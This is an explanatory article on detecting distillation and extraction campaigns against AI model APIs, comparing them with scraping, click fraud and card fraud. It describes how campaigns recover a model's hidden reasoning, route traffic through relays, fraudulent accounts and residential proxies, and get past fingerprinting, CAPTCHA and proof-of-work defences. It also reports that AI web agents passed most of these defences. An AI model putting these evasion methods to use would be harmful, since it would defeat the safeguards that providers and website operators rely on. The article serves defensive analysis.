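# What bot mitigation, anti-scraping and fraud analytics teach about detecting extraction through AI model APIs

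## What is API extraction, and why compare it with scraping and fraud?

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. Companies that build large AI models sell access to them this way, so customers receive a model's answers but never the model itself. A customer opens an account, receives a secret key and writes software that attaches the key to every request. Each request contains a prompt, the model returns text, and the provider usually charges for both by the token (a word or a fragment of one). Customers can also reach the same models through monthly subscriptions, cloud platforms that host them, and aggregators that offer many companies' models through one interface.

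Answers, though, are good training material. In distillation, developers send a large set of inputs to a strong "teacher" model, record its responses, and train a second "student" model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute is over doing this with someone else's model without permission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematically taking a model's outputs or reasoning, without authorisation, to train, copy or improve another model (*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, statement of 30 September 2026). An extraction campaign is an organised effort to collect outputs for that purpose.

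The simplest thing a campaign can collect is good responses to copy. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, describes other uses of its Claude models. Some prompts made Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that its scores could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. Others asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Providers try to withhold that reasoning because it can help a rival reproduce what the model does. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI sends the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with each new request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Much of the activity that providers disclosed in September 2026 consisted of attempts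 to recover this hidden reasoning in readable form.

### Why a campaign uses many accounts

Someone could in principle send every question from a single account, but that account would be easy to notice and close. If the same traffic is spread over thousands of accounts, it can continue when any one of them is closed, and each account's share may look like an ordinary customer's. Providers also commonly limit how fast one account can send requests, so using more accounts raises the total rate. In traffic it attributed to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, Anthropic saw identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It interpreted these as load balancing, which means dividing work among several channels for speed and reliability, and which in this case would also help avoid detection.

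Geography is another reason. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, so a lab there has to go through an intermediary. This is often a relay, also known as a proxy service or "transfer station", which resells model access by forwarding other people's requests through accounts it controls. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), relays create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* summarises a committee report which found that open-source tools do the rerouting, and that people had copied and modified two of the public code repositories about 11,000 times.

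Relays make detection harder by mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, many of whom presumably just want to use the model. Some relays also save those customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax, another Chinese lab, set up its own relay behind a shell company. It also alleges that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude and collected the exchanges for training. If so, part of the extraction traffic consists of real questions from people who wanted the answers, and inspecting those prompts one at a time would reveal nothing odd.

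When a lab writes the prompts itself, repetition may reveal the extraction. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that tells the model it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultancy might send that prompt, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

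### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that Chinese companies were relying on networks of unauthorised resellers. The same day, Google published a report on a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to replicate the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* covers both.

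Anthropic followed on 23 February with larger figures of over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, which is not much for a customer who has built a model into a product. Usage per account varied widely, since Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts and so must have averaged thousands of exchanges on each.

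Anthropic cited several kinds of evidence for its attributions: network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It said the metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

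By September the totals had grown about tenfold. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot. It attributed over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, over 3.4 million to Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) in 17 days of June and July, and over 400,000 to the electronics company Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. The Alibaba case also shows that a ban may achieve little. Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies (services that route traffic through household internet connections), but the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account does not necessarily belong to one lab.

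OpenAI's case, disclosed on 30 September, involved far fewer requests. Activity began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July the company logged 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI said it had fully disrupted by 28 July. In one method, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model in another transcribe it. OpenAI has since closed that pathway.

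The average number of requests per account per day, calculated from the reported figures, gives a sense of how different these operations look to the provider.

| Activity | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 860 | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 | Anthropic |
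| Moonshot, forwarding its users' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 | Anthropic |
| July spike at OpenAI | over 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | about 2 | Tom's Hardware |

These are averages, and an operator who rotates through accounts will send more requests through the active ones. Still, two requests a day is fewer than many casual users send.

The US government has made the broadest accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described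 traffic that switches automatically to another pathway when a provider blocks the first, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers. The warning signs they listed include new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and usage out of proportion to the subscription. The White House science office had made a similar finding about industrial-scale campaigns in a memorandum of 23 April, cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

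The advisory has at least one error, either in its dates or in its list of models. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it drew on includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

### The replies, and how far to trust the figures

Every number above comes from an accuser, and the accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three labs in the February disclosure had responded publicly by the time it went to press. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment on the advisory, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, but that was before the September disclosures.

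A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the charge baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide and accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Computer Weekly adds that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without consent, and that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books. Those accusations are relevant to whether the companies deserve sympathy, but not to whether the campaigns happened.

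The technical part of the story is better supported than some others. Tom's Hardware describes a paper, dated 10 August, in which independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by a related method, and OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses. It also seems hard to doubt that large relay networks exist, given how many separate parties describe them.

The evidence linking a network of accounts to a named company is weaker, because outsiders cannot inspect the records behind it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot without citing any technical evidence, and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also left open whether a single actor was behind all the activity, and gave no success rate. Anthropic published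 more of its reasoning, but it argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, so it had a policy interest in the result as well as a commercial one.

### Scraping, click fraud and card fraud

Whoever runs these networks, the provider has to find customers who misrepresent themselves, using only their behavior and the traces they leave. Others have worked on versions of this problem for more than two decades.

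Scraping is the automated copying of a website's content, such as prices, flight listings or news articles. The scraper may be a competitor, a data reseller or a company building an AI training set. A website normally serves pages to anyone who requests them, so the operator has to judge visitors by their network address, the technical details their browser reveals and how they move through the site. Operators welcome some scrapers, especially search engines. Unwelcome scrapers tend to imitate people, and they spread requests over many addresses for much the same reasons that an extraction campaign spreads them over many accounts.

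Click fraud exploits advertising that charges by the click. The owner of a website that carries ads earns a share of each payment, and so has a motive to generate clicks using programs or paid workers with no interest in the product. A competitor may do the same to exhaust an advertiser's budget. The advertising network has to decide which clicks to charge for. It can check whether clicks lead to purchases, but most legitimate clicks don't either.

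In card fraud, someone pays with another person's card or card number. The bank that issued the card sees the amount, merchant, time and place, compares them with the card's history, and must approve or decline the payment while the customer waits. If it approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder will often notice the charge on a statement and dispute it. The bank then learns of the fraud, late but fairly reliably, and can use the case to improve its detector.

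| | Scraping | Click fraud | Card fraud | API extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary takes | Content such as prices, listings and articles | Advertisers' money, click by click | Goods, services or cash at someone else's expense | Model answers and reasoning, as training data |
| What the defender sees | Network address, browser details, order and pace of page requests | The click, the page and device it came from, sometimes a later purchase | Amount, merchant, time, place, the card's history | Account and payment details, network address, timing and usually the full text of requests and answers |
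| Is automation itself suspicious? | Often, with exceptions for search engines and other welcome crawlers | Yes, since advertisers pay to reach people | Sometimes: subscriptions renew automatically, but rapid strings of attempts are a warning | No, since an API exists for programs to use |
| How the truth becomes known | Rarely for certain, though copied content may turn up elsewhere | Indirectly, from missing sales or an investigation | The cardholder disputes the charge, often weeks later | Seldom, through investigation or inference from a rival's behaviour |
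| Can the loss be reversed? | No, the site can only stop further copying | Largely, by refunding the advertiser and withholding the website owner's share | Partly: the cardholder gets the money back, and the merchant or bank bears the loss | No, the provider can close accounts but the answers are gone |

An API provider has one advantage over the other defenders because it can usually read everything a suspect asks for. There are exceptions. Anthropic describes a platform that hid what its users were sending by using a zero-data-retention service, in which the provider does not keep the content of requests. The row on automation shows a disadvantage. A website often learns most of what it needs by establishing that a visitor is a program, but an API provider learns nothing from this.

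The problems also overlap in practice. When a relay opens accounts with stolen cards, the provider faces ordinary card fraud as well as extraction, and a cardholder who disputes the charge exposes the account regardless of what its prompts looked like. The provider doesn't get this signal when a campaign pays with valid cards.

### How to measure a detector

A fraud detector can miss fraudulent cases and flag legitimate ones. The base rate is the share of all cases that are fraudulent. Recall is the share of fraudulent cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, so an investigator can use it to judge how far to trust a flag.

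People easily confuse a low false-positive rate with high precision. If legitimate customers vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, a detector that flags only a tiny share of the legitimate ones can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. For the same reason, a detector that has high precision where fraud is common can have much lower precision where fraud is rare, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

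Calculating any of these figures requires labels that record which past cases were fraudulent and which were legitimate. Card issuers get many of their labels from customers' disputes. Customers don't report that a model's answers have become training data, so an API provider has to make its own labels by investigation. Its recall is almost impossible to know, because calculating it would require a count of the campaigns that nobody found. In February, Anthropic disclosed 24,000 accounts that it had caught, but it published no estimate of how many it had missed and no count of the legitimate customers it had flagged by mistake.

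## How do websites recognise bots, and what remains when every client is a program?

A website's operator can learn about a visitor in stages. The server first sees the connection's network address. The client and server then set up encryption, and how the client does this depends on its software. The client next sends its request, with headers in which it names its browser and operating system. A script on the page can inspect the browser from inside, and the site can also set a puzzle or watch how the visitor moves around. The early checks use few resources and visitors never notice them, while the later ones reveal more but take time and annoy people.

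A French team tested most of these stages in early 2026 (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). They built honeypots, which are websites that exist only to attract bots, and put different defences on nine of them. They then sent 12 tools to the sites. Three were simple scrapers, which download a page's code without running it. Three were automation frameworks, which steer a real browser through a fixed script. The other six were web agents, in which a language model reads the page and decides what to click. An agent generally had to fill in and submit a short form for its visit to count as a success. The team collected complete data on 1,383 visits, including some they made by hand as a human baseline.

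### The address, and what residential proxies do to it

Every network address belongs to a block that some organisation runs, such as a home internet provider, a university or a cloud company. Address reputation combines the type of organisation with records of past abuse. Few people browse from a data centre, so an online shop has some reason to distrust a visitor who does.

This is a weak test on its own. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits to their own honeypot from 20 services that sell "realistic and undetectable traffic", mostly to website owners who want to inflate their advertising income. They gave each service a different web address, so they knew that every request to those addresses came from a bot. They recorded 507,080 requests between September and November 2023. About 83% came from networks on public block lists, but ordinary people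 use some of those networks too, so a site can't refuse them all. A more precise list of individual IP addresses covered only 16% of the requests.

Residential proxies make the problem worse. A customer's program sends its request to the proxy company's gateway, which passes it to a device in somebody's home, and that device connects to the website. According to *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026), some people are paid to install the proxy software on their devices. In other cases, the proxy company pays the makers of games or weather apps to include it, and the phone's owner may not realise. Bright Data, the largest provider, has over 72 million household IP addresses. According to *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), customers can usually choose the country and city of the home device, and can either keep the same connection for a while or switch to another every few minutes.

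The website then sees an address that an internet provider assigned to a household. *Free Proxies Unmasked* (Mehanna, Rudametkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that protection services are less likely to block such an address than one in a data centre. If a site does block it, the household loses access too, and the scraper switches to another household's address. In the French test, the cloud versions of two agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, each connected through about 35 networks, and a reputation service flagged no more than 2% of their addresses.

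### Timing a proxy

A proxy adds distance, which a server can detect by timing replies. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) compares two round-trip times, the time a message takes to reach the other end and come back. Suppose someone in India connects to an American website through a proxy in Canada. A script on the page has the browser answer a message, which takes 250 milliseconds because the message has to travel to India and back. The Canadian machine answers a lower-level network message in 35 milliseconds. The two times would be similar without a proxy, so the server can infer one from the 215-millisecond gap.

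Ramesh and colleagues set their threshold at 50 milliseconds, and 98% of direct connections stayed below it. Virtual private networks (VPNs) also relay traffic through another machine, and 89% of VPN connections exceeded the threshold in controlled tests, but only 64% did when volunteers around the world tried the system. Most of the missed connections used a VPN server within 650 miles of the user. The method will therefore probably miss someone using a nearby proxy, but it should much more easily detect a lab in China using a household connection in Ohio.

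The method needs a script in the visitor's browser, but another version doesn't. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) notes that when traffic passes through a residential proxy, the basic connection and the encrypted session often have different round-trip times. The times differ because the home device answers the first and the customer's own machine answers the second. A server can measure both during connection setup.

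The signal disappears if the proxy company tries to hide it. When Ali and colleagues simulated a provider that changed the timing of its traffic, the recall of round-trip methods fell from 99% to 8%. They built an alternative based on traffic patterns, and report that a website could use it to catch 98% of proxy connections while flagging fewer than 0.2% of direct ones. But their "direct" traffic came from scripts browsing on an emulated phone, so the false-positive rate among real households could be quite different. Plenty of honest people also use proxies and VPNs, so even a perfect proxy detector wouldn't establish that a visitor was a scraper.

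### The handshake and the headers

Secure connections use the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol. The client opens with an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, that lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and optional extensions it supports. Different programs send different lists. JA4, a widely used fingerprinting method, condenses the list into a short code that a site can compare with the codes of known software.

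A residential proxy doesn't change this code. The home device forwards the encrypted traffic without opening it, so the Client Hello still comes from the customer's program. A scraper can therefore connect through a thousand homes and show the same handshake each time. Matching handshakes are weak evidence of a single scraper, though, because millions of people share a handshake too. Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, produced a JA4 code that no other tool in the test did. Agents that ran on the researchers' laptops and used the installed copy of Chrome had the same codes as a person using Chrome.

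After the handshake, the client sends its request with a User-Agent header, a line of text that names its browser and operating system. The client can send any text there, and many bot operators choose it carelessly. In *Shy Guys*, Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses only a server's ordinary logs. It flags clients that call themselves bots, that lack the standard opening found in nearly every browser's header, or that claim to be a browser that has been out of date for at least two years. One of the most common headers in their logs, sent with 93,610 requests, named Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP. They also found that few bots fetch the favicon, the small icon that a browser shows in its tab.

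The detector was tested on human traffic from a university's course website, where students had to log in to submit work, and on bot traffic from a honeypot. It caught 67.7% of the bot requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Existing lists of known bots caught between 8% and 18% of the bot requests, but this comparison rather favours the new detector, because such lists mainly look for bots that identify themselves. Operators whose bots visit an empty honeypot also have little reason to disguise them well, so the detector would probably catch a smaller share of requests from a scraper that targeted specific content and copied the header of an up-to-date browser.

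Bots make roughly half of all web requests. At that base rate, a flag from this detector would be right about 96% of the time. If bots made only one request in a hundred, a flag would be right less than one time in five, even with the same recall and false-positive rate. Website operators can use fairly crude detectors partly because bots are so common.

### Contradictions inside the browser

A script on the page can read much more than the headers contain, including the screen size, installed fonts, number of processor cores and which permissions the browser grants. Together these form a browser fingerprint, which may be distinctive enough to recognise a returning device. The fingerprint can also expose automation directly, because the standard automation frameworks set a browser property that shows they are in control.

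Bot operators respond by altering the fingerprint, but altering everything consistently is hard. One agent in the French test, Crawl4AI, sent a header naming an older version of Chrome, while a script could still read the true version from the browser. In its "stealth" mode, it also reported a non-standard value for the notifications permission. Stealth modes often made tools easier to detect. BrowserUse's stealth mode sent traffic from data-centre addresses with poor reputations, although its normal mode used residential ones.

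*FP-Inconsistent* tested how well two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, caught disguised bot traffic purchased for its honeypot in 2023. Their makers advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%, but DataDome caught 55.44% of the requests and BotD 47.07%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two products' evasion rates, as its results table shows.) The detectors also missed different bots. One bot service got 75% of its requests past DataDome but only 10% past BotD, while another got 11% past DataDome and all of its requests past BotD.

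Venugopalan and colleagues then searched for contradictions systematically. Real devices come in a limited number of configurations, so a given phone model goes with only a few screen sizes. Bots that invent fingerprints produce many more combinations. The researchers counted the combinations for each pair of traits, examined the pairs with suspiciously many, and wrote rules to flag the impossible combinations. They also looked for traits that changed over time on what was supposedly one device. The rules cut the bot traffic that escaped DataDome by 48% and the bot traffic that escaped BotD by 45%, which would raise the share caught to roughly 77% and 71%. They also flagged about 3% of traffic from real users.

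Fayolle and colleagues measured what each layer contributes by training a classifier to identify whether a person or a tool made each visit, and which tool. They left out the simple scrapers, which can't run the page's script.

| Information the classifier used | Share of visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| TLS handshake | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Address and handshake | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
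| All of these | 99% |

The last figure is impressive, but the classifier only had to choose among tools it had already seen, and the "humans" were the researchers using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux laptops. The result shows that today's agents leave distinguishable traces, but not how often a website would mistake a customer for an agent, because real customers use a much wider variety of devices. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

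### Puzzles, proof-of-work and behaviour

If a site still can't tell whether a visitor is a bot, it can present a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to read distorted text, but machine learning now does this well, and bot operators can also pay people to solve them. Newer versions often show no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visitor using signals such as cookies, browsing history and cursor movements, and the site's owner decides how to use the score.

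Proof-of-work requires the client to do a computation instead. The server sends a string of characters, and the client has to find something to add to it so that a standard mathematical function, called a hash, gives a result starting with a certain number of zeros. The client can only find this by trial and error, but the server can check the answer with a single calculation. One visitor barely notices the delay, but a scraper fetching a million pages has to repeat the work a million times. Anubis, an open-source program that many small sites use against AI crawlers, works this way.

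This is how many tools of each kind got through in the French test. An agent counts as getting through if it succeeded in at least one configuration the researchers tried.

| Defence | Simple scrapers (of 3) | Automation frameworks (of 3) | Web agents (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file asking bots to stay away | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that may require a click | 0 | 0 | 3 |
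| Anubis proof-of-work | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile, a mostly invisible browser check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cloudflare's free bot-fighting and AI-blocking tools | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rules, Prosopo and Anubis together | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rules and both Cloudflare defences together | 0 | 0 | 5 |

OpenClaw passed everything, but Claude for Chrome did so only with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. With Opus 4.5, it found the right place to click on the Prosopo CAPTCHA but failed to click it. Newer models have since replaced both, so current agents probably do at least as well. Anubis stopped only the tools that couldn't run its script. Cloudflare's free tools let all three scrapers through because, as far as the researchers could tell, the tools blocked only traffic from known data centres, and the scrapers used a university's addresses.

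The agents that passed every defence still had recognisable fingerprints. The deployed defences either didn't check for these or didn't block requests that had them. Some site owners wouldn't want to block agents, since an agent may be booking a train ticket for a paying customer. ChatGPT Agent even signs its requests so that sites can recognise it.

The remaining way to recognise a bot is by its behaviour. A script on the page can record pointer movements, scrolling and typing, and the server can log the order in which a visitor opens pages. Fayolle and colleagues cite work by Wang and others which suggests that web agents are easier to detect by behaviour than by browser fingerprint. But researchers have built bots that produce convincing clicks and keystrokes, so behavioural detection is unlikely to give websites a lasting advantage.

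### What is left at a model API

The operator of a model API can use little of this to judge individual requests. An API request loads no web page, so the operator can't run a script to read the screen size, time a reply from the browser or track the pointer. This also rules out browser fingerprinting, the strongest layer in the French test. A CAPTCHA on each request would shut out legitimate customers, whose programs are supposed to run unattended.

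Address reputation is still usable but much less informative, because business software normally runs in data centres. If anything, a large volume of API traffic from household connections is more unusual, although some developers work from home. Addresses are still useful for enforcing regional restrictions, and round-trip times might help detect residential proxies, which Anthropic found in the Alibaba case. If a client using a proxy in an American household is across the Pacific, the two round-trip times in the handshake should differ by well over 50 milliseconds, unless the proxy company hides the difference.

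A relay can avoid this test without special measures because it opens its own connection to the provider. The basic connection and the encrypted session both end at the relay's server, so their times match. The provider accurately measures the distance to the relay, but the people who wrote the prompts may be anywhere. The discrepancy returns only if the relay itself uses a residential proxy, and it then reveals the location of the relay's server, not that of its customers.

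The TLS handshake is more useful, because API clients have to perform it too. Providers publish their own libraries and coding tools, so they know what genuine copies send. If a request's headers name the official coding tool but its handshake belongs to different software, something has been altered. This check should matter most for monthly subscriptions that customers are meant to use through the provider's own applications. The handshake can't separate good programs from bad ones, because many honest companies use the same programming library with the same settings.

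Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies' advisory lists sudden changes in an account's identifying metadata as a warning sign, and describes operators who strip identifying information from their requests. Missing information may also be a clue if the genuine software always supplies it. But a customer's metadata will also change abruptly when they update a library or move to another cloud company. No one seems to have run an API equivalent of the purchased-traffic experiment, which would show how often these checks catch a relay or mistake a customer for one.

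Fingerprints may be more useful for connecting accounts than for judging them one at a time. Two hundred seemingly unrelated customers with the same rare combination of library version, settings and handshake are worth investigating, even if none of them looks suspicious alone. The cloud agents in the French test were easy to recognise because each ran in a uniform environment, and an operator who runs thousands of accounts has the same incentive to standardise. The combination has to be rare, because unrelated customers who install a popular library with its default settings will also share a fingerprint.

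All of this assumes that the client connects directly to the provider. When requests come through a cloud platform or an aggregator, the provider sees that company's machines, handshake and addresses instead of the client's. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. In such cases, only the intermediary can examine the client.

The full set of web techniques is still available wherever a person is supposed to use a browser, including the sign-up page, the payment form, the console where customers create keys, and the consumer chat website. A sign-up page is a sensible place for a difficult check because a real customer passes through it only once, but an operator also needs to beat it only once per account. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 700 exchanges each, so even a fairly expensive way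 past the sign-up page adds little to the cost of an answer. The French results aren't encouraging either, since the agents there had to do almost exactly this task, filling in a form behind a CAPTCHA. Operators who steal keys or buy existing accounts don't go through the sign-up page.

### Making each query cost computation

Proof-of-work is the one challenge that would suit a program, because a program can solve it without human help. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes attaching a puzzle to each query and making the puzzle harder for users who seem to be extracting the model. The answers stay accurate, which is an advantage over defences that deliberately degrade them.

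The difficulty depends on an estimate of how much each answer reveals. The provider trains a group of models, called teachers, on its own data and has them vote on the query. The answer reveals little about the data behind the model if nearly all the teachers agree, and more if the vote is split. The estimate comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output discloses about the data that produced it.

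The provider adds up these costs for each user and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. If the gap is x, the puzzle should take time proportional to a^x, where the provider chooses a (the researchers used 1.0075). The delay grows exponentially with the gap, so a small gap has little effect but a large one soon causes a long delay. The server then converts the time into the number of leading zeros the puzzle requires. A puzzle that requires k zeros in binary takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work.

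Dziedzic and colleagues tested the system on small image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of ten categories. The table gives their results for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. "Accuracy" is the share of pictures the copied model classified correctly.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Increase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
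| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 1.2 times | 66% |
| Knockoff attack, using photographs from another collection | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 23,921 seconds | 161 times | 64% |
| DataFree attack, using artificial images | 20 million | 322,000 seconds | 2.95 million seconds | 9 times | 87% |
| MixMatch attack, using photographs of the right kind | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 1.2 times | 92% |

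The defence works well against attackers whose images don't resemble an ordinary user's. It hardly slowed MixMatch, which produced the best copy with the fewest queries, because MixMatch used realistic images. The paper notes that an attacker may not be able to collect such images. Realistic queries for a language model are much easier to get. For instance, an attacker can forward users' questions, as Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek did.

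The delay depends on each user's running total, so an operator can also keep every total low by spreading queries over thousands of accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues note that each account still has to solve its puzzles, and suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, regardless of who sends it. They left building and testing this to future work. Per-query difficulty would remove the advantage of extra accounts, but it would also discard the accumulated history, which matters because an individual extraction query may look entirely normal.

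This estimate would also be hard to make for a frontier language model. The experiments used 50 teacher models for CIFAR10 and 250 for two simpler datasets. Training even 50 versions of a frontier model would be prohibitively expensive, and written answers don't come from a short list of categories that the models could vote on. A provider would need some other measure of how much information an answer reveals.

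Even if it had one, the puzzles might not deter a well-funded lab. The Knockoff attacker above spent about 2.7 seconds of computation per query. At that rate, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure would have required around 12,000 hours of processor time, or half a day on a thousand cores. The provider could make the puzzles harder, but it would then need to be very confident that it wasn't punishing heavy legitimate users.

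Later research gives little reason to expect the 2022 results to carry over. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists raising the attacker's query cost among the existing families of defence, but finds that the assumptions behind earlier defences don't transfer directly to text. For example, two older detectors assume that an account is used either only for extraction or not for extraction at all, which isn't true of a relay. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports that researchers have generally tested defences and the ways around them in isolation, instead of following an attack through to the finished copy.

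Proof-of-work also makes more sense for websites than for APIs. Computer scientists first proposed it in the early 1990s to combat junk mail, which was a problem largely because sending a message cost almost nothing. Web pages are also free to request, so a computational puzzle can deter scrapers who would otherwise face no charge. A model API already charges for every token, and a few more seconds of computation are unlikely to stop attackers who are willing to pay that bill or charge it to a stolen card.

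## Can request rates and timing expose a campaign?

An API provider may know little about the client behind a request, but it always knows which account to bill and when the request arrived. The simplest control that uses this information is a rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer can send in a given period. Once a customer reaches the cap, further requests return errors until the period ends.

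The provider has to decide how high to set the cap. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other firms' websites, explains in *Volumetric Abuse Detection* how it derives caps from past traffic. It counts each session's requests in 10-minute periods over the previous seven days and recommends a cap based on the distribution of the counts. It does this separately for each operation, since people log in much more often than they reset a password. Counting by session instead of network address avoids penalising people who share an address. If the data give only low confidence, Cloudflare advises customers to record violations and check for false positives before blocking anyone. It offers these caps as protection against blatant abuse, and directs customers who want to stop bots altogether to its other products.

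### Counts and anomaly scores

A velocity feature is also a count or sum over a recent window, but it feeds a rule or a statistical model instead of triggering a refusal by itself. It can count things other than requests. *Account sharing*, from the device-recognition vendor Fingerprint, recommends counting the devices, network addresses and countries an account is used from within a short time. It also recommends checking for "impossible travel", where an account appears in two distant places too quickly for one person to have travelled between them. Fingerprint concedes that a household with several devices looks a lot like a shared account. Sharing is harder to identify with API keys, because a business with servers on two continents may use the same key on both within a second.

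Heavy traffic from an address can be routine for one organisation and unusual for another. *Learning to Customize Network Security Rules* (2017) describes a detector for a cloud network that can learn this difference. For each outside address, the detector measures the percentage of inactive hours and the average, maximum and standard deviation of hourly and daily volume. It computes each feature for the whole cloud, one organisation, one virtual machine and one endpoint.

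An anomaly score turns such features into a measure of how unusual a customer is. One option is to compare an account with its own history. If an account averages 200 requests a day with a standard deviation of 50, a day with 500 requests is six standard deviations above its average. Lyons and Gao (2024), in *Defend Against Account Abuse in Financial Services*, recommend this approach for bank accounts, with a profile of each customer's usual devices, locations, networks and hours. It should also work for stolen API keys, because the thief's requests will probably differ from the owner's. It is much less useful against an account opened for extraction, which has no legitimate history for comparison. If such an account sends the same number of requests every day, its daily volume will never look unusual against its own history.

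The other option is to compare the account with its peers. A simple example is Fingerprint's *High Activity Device*, which flags the top 2% of devices by daily visits. A rule like this always flags 2%, so on a service with a million active accounts, it would produce 20,000 flags a day even if every customer were honest.

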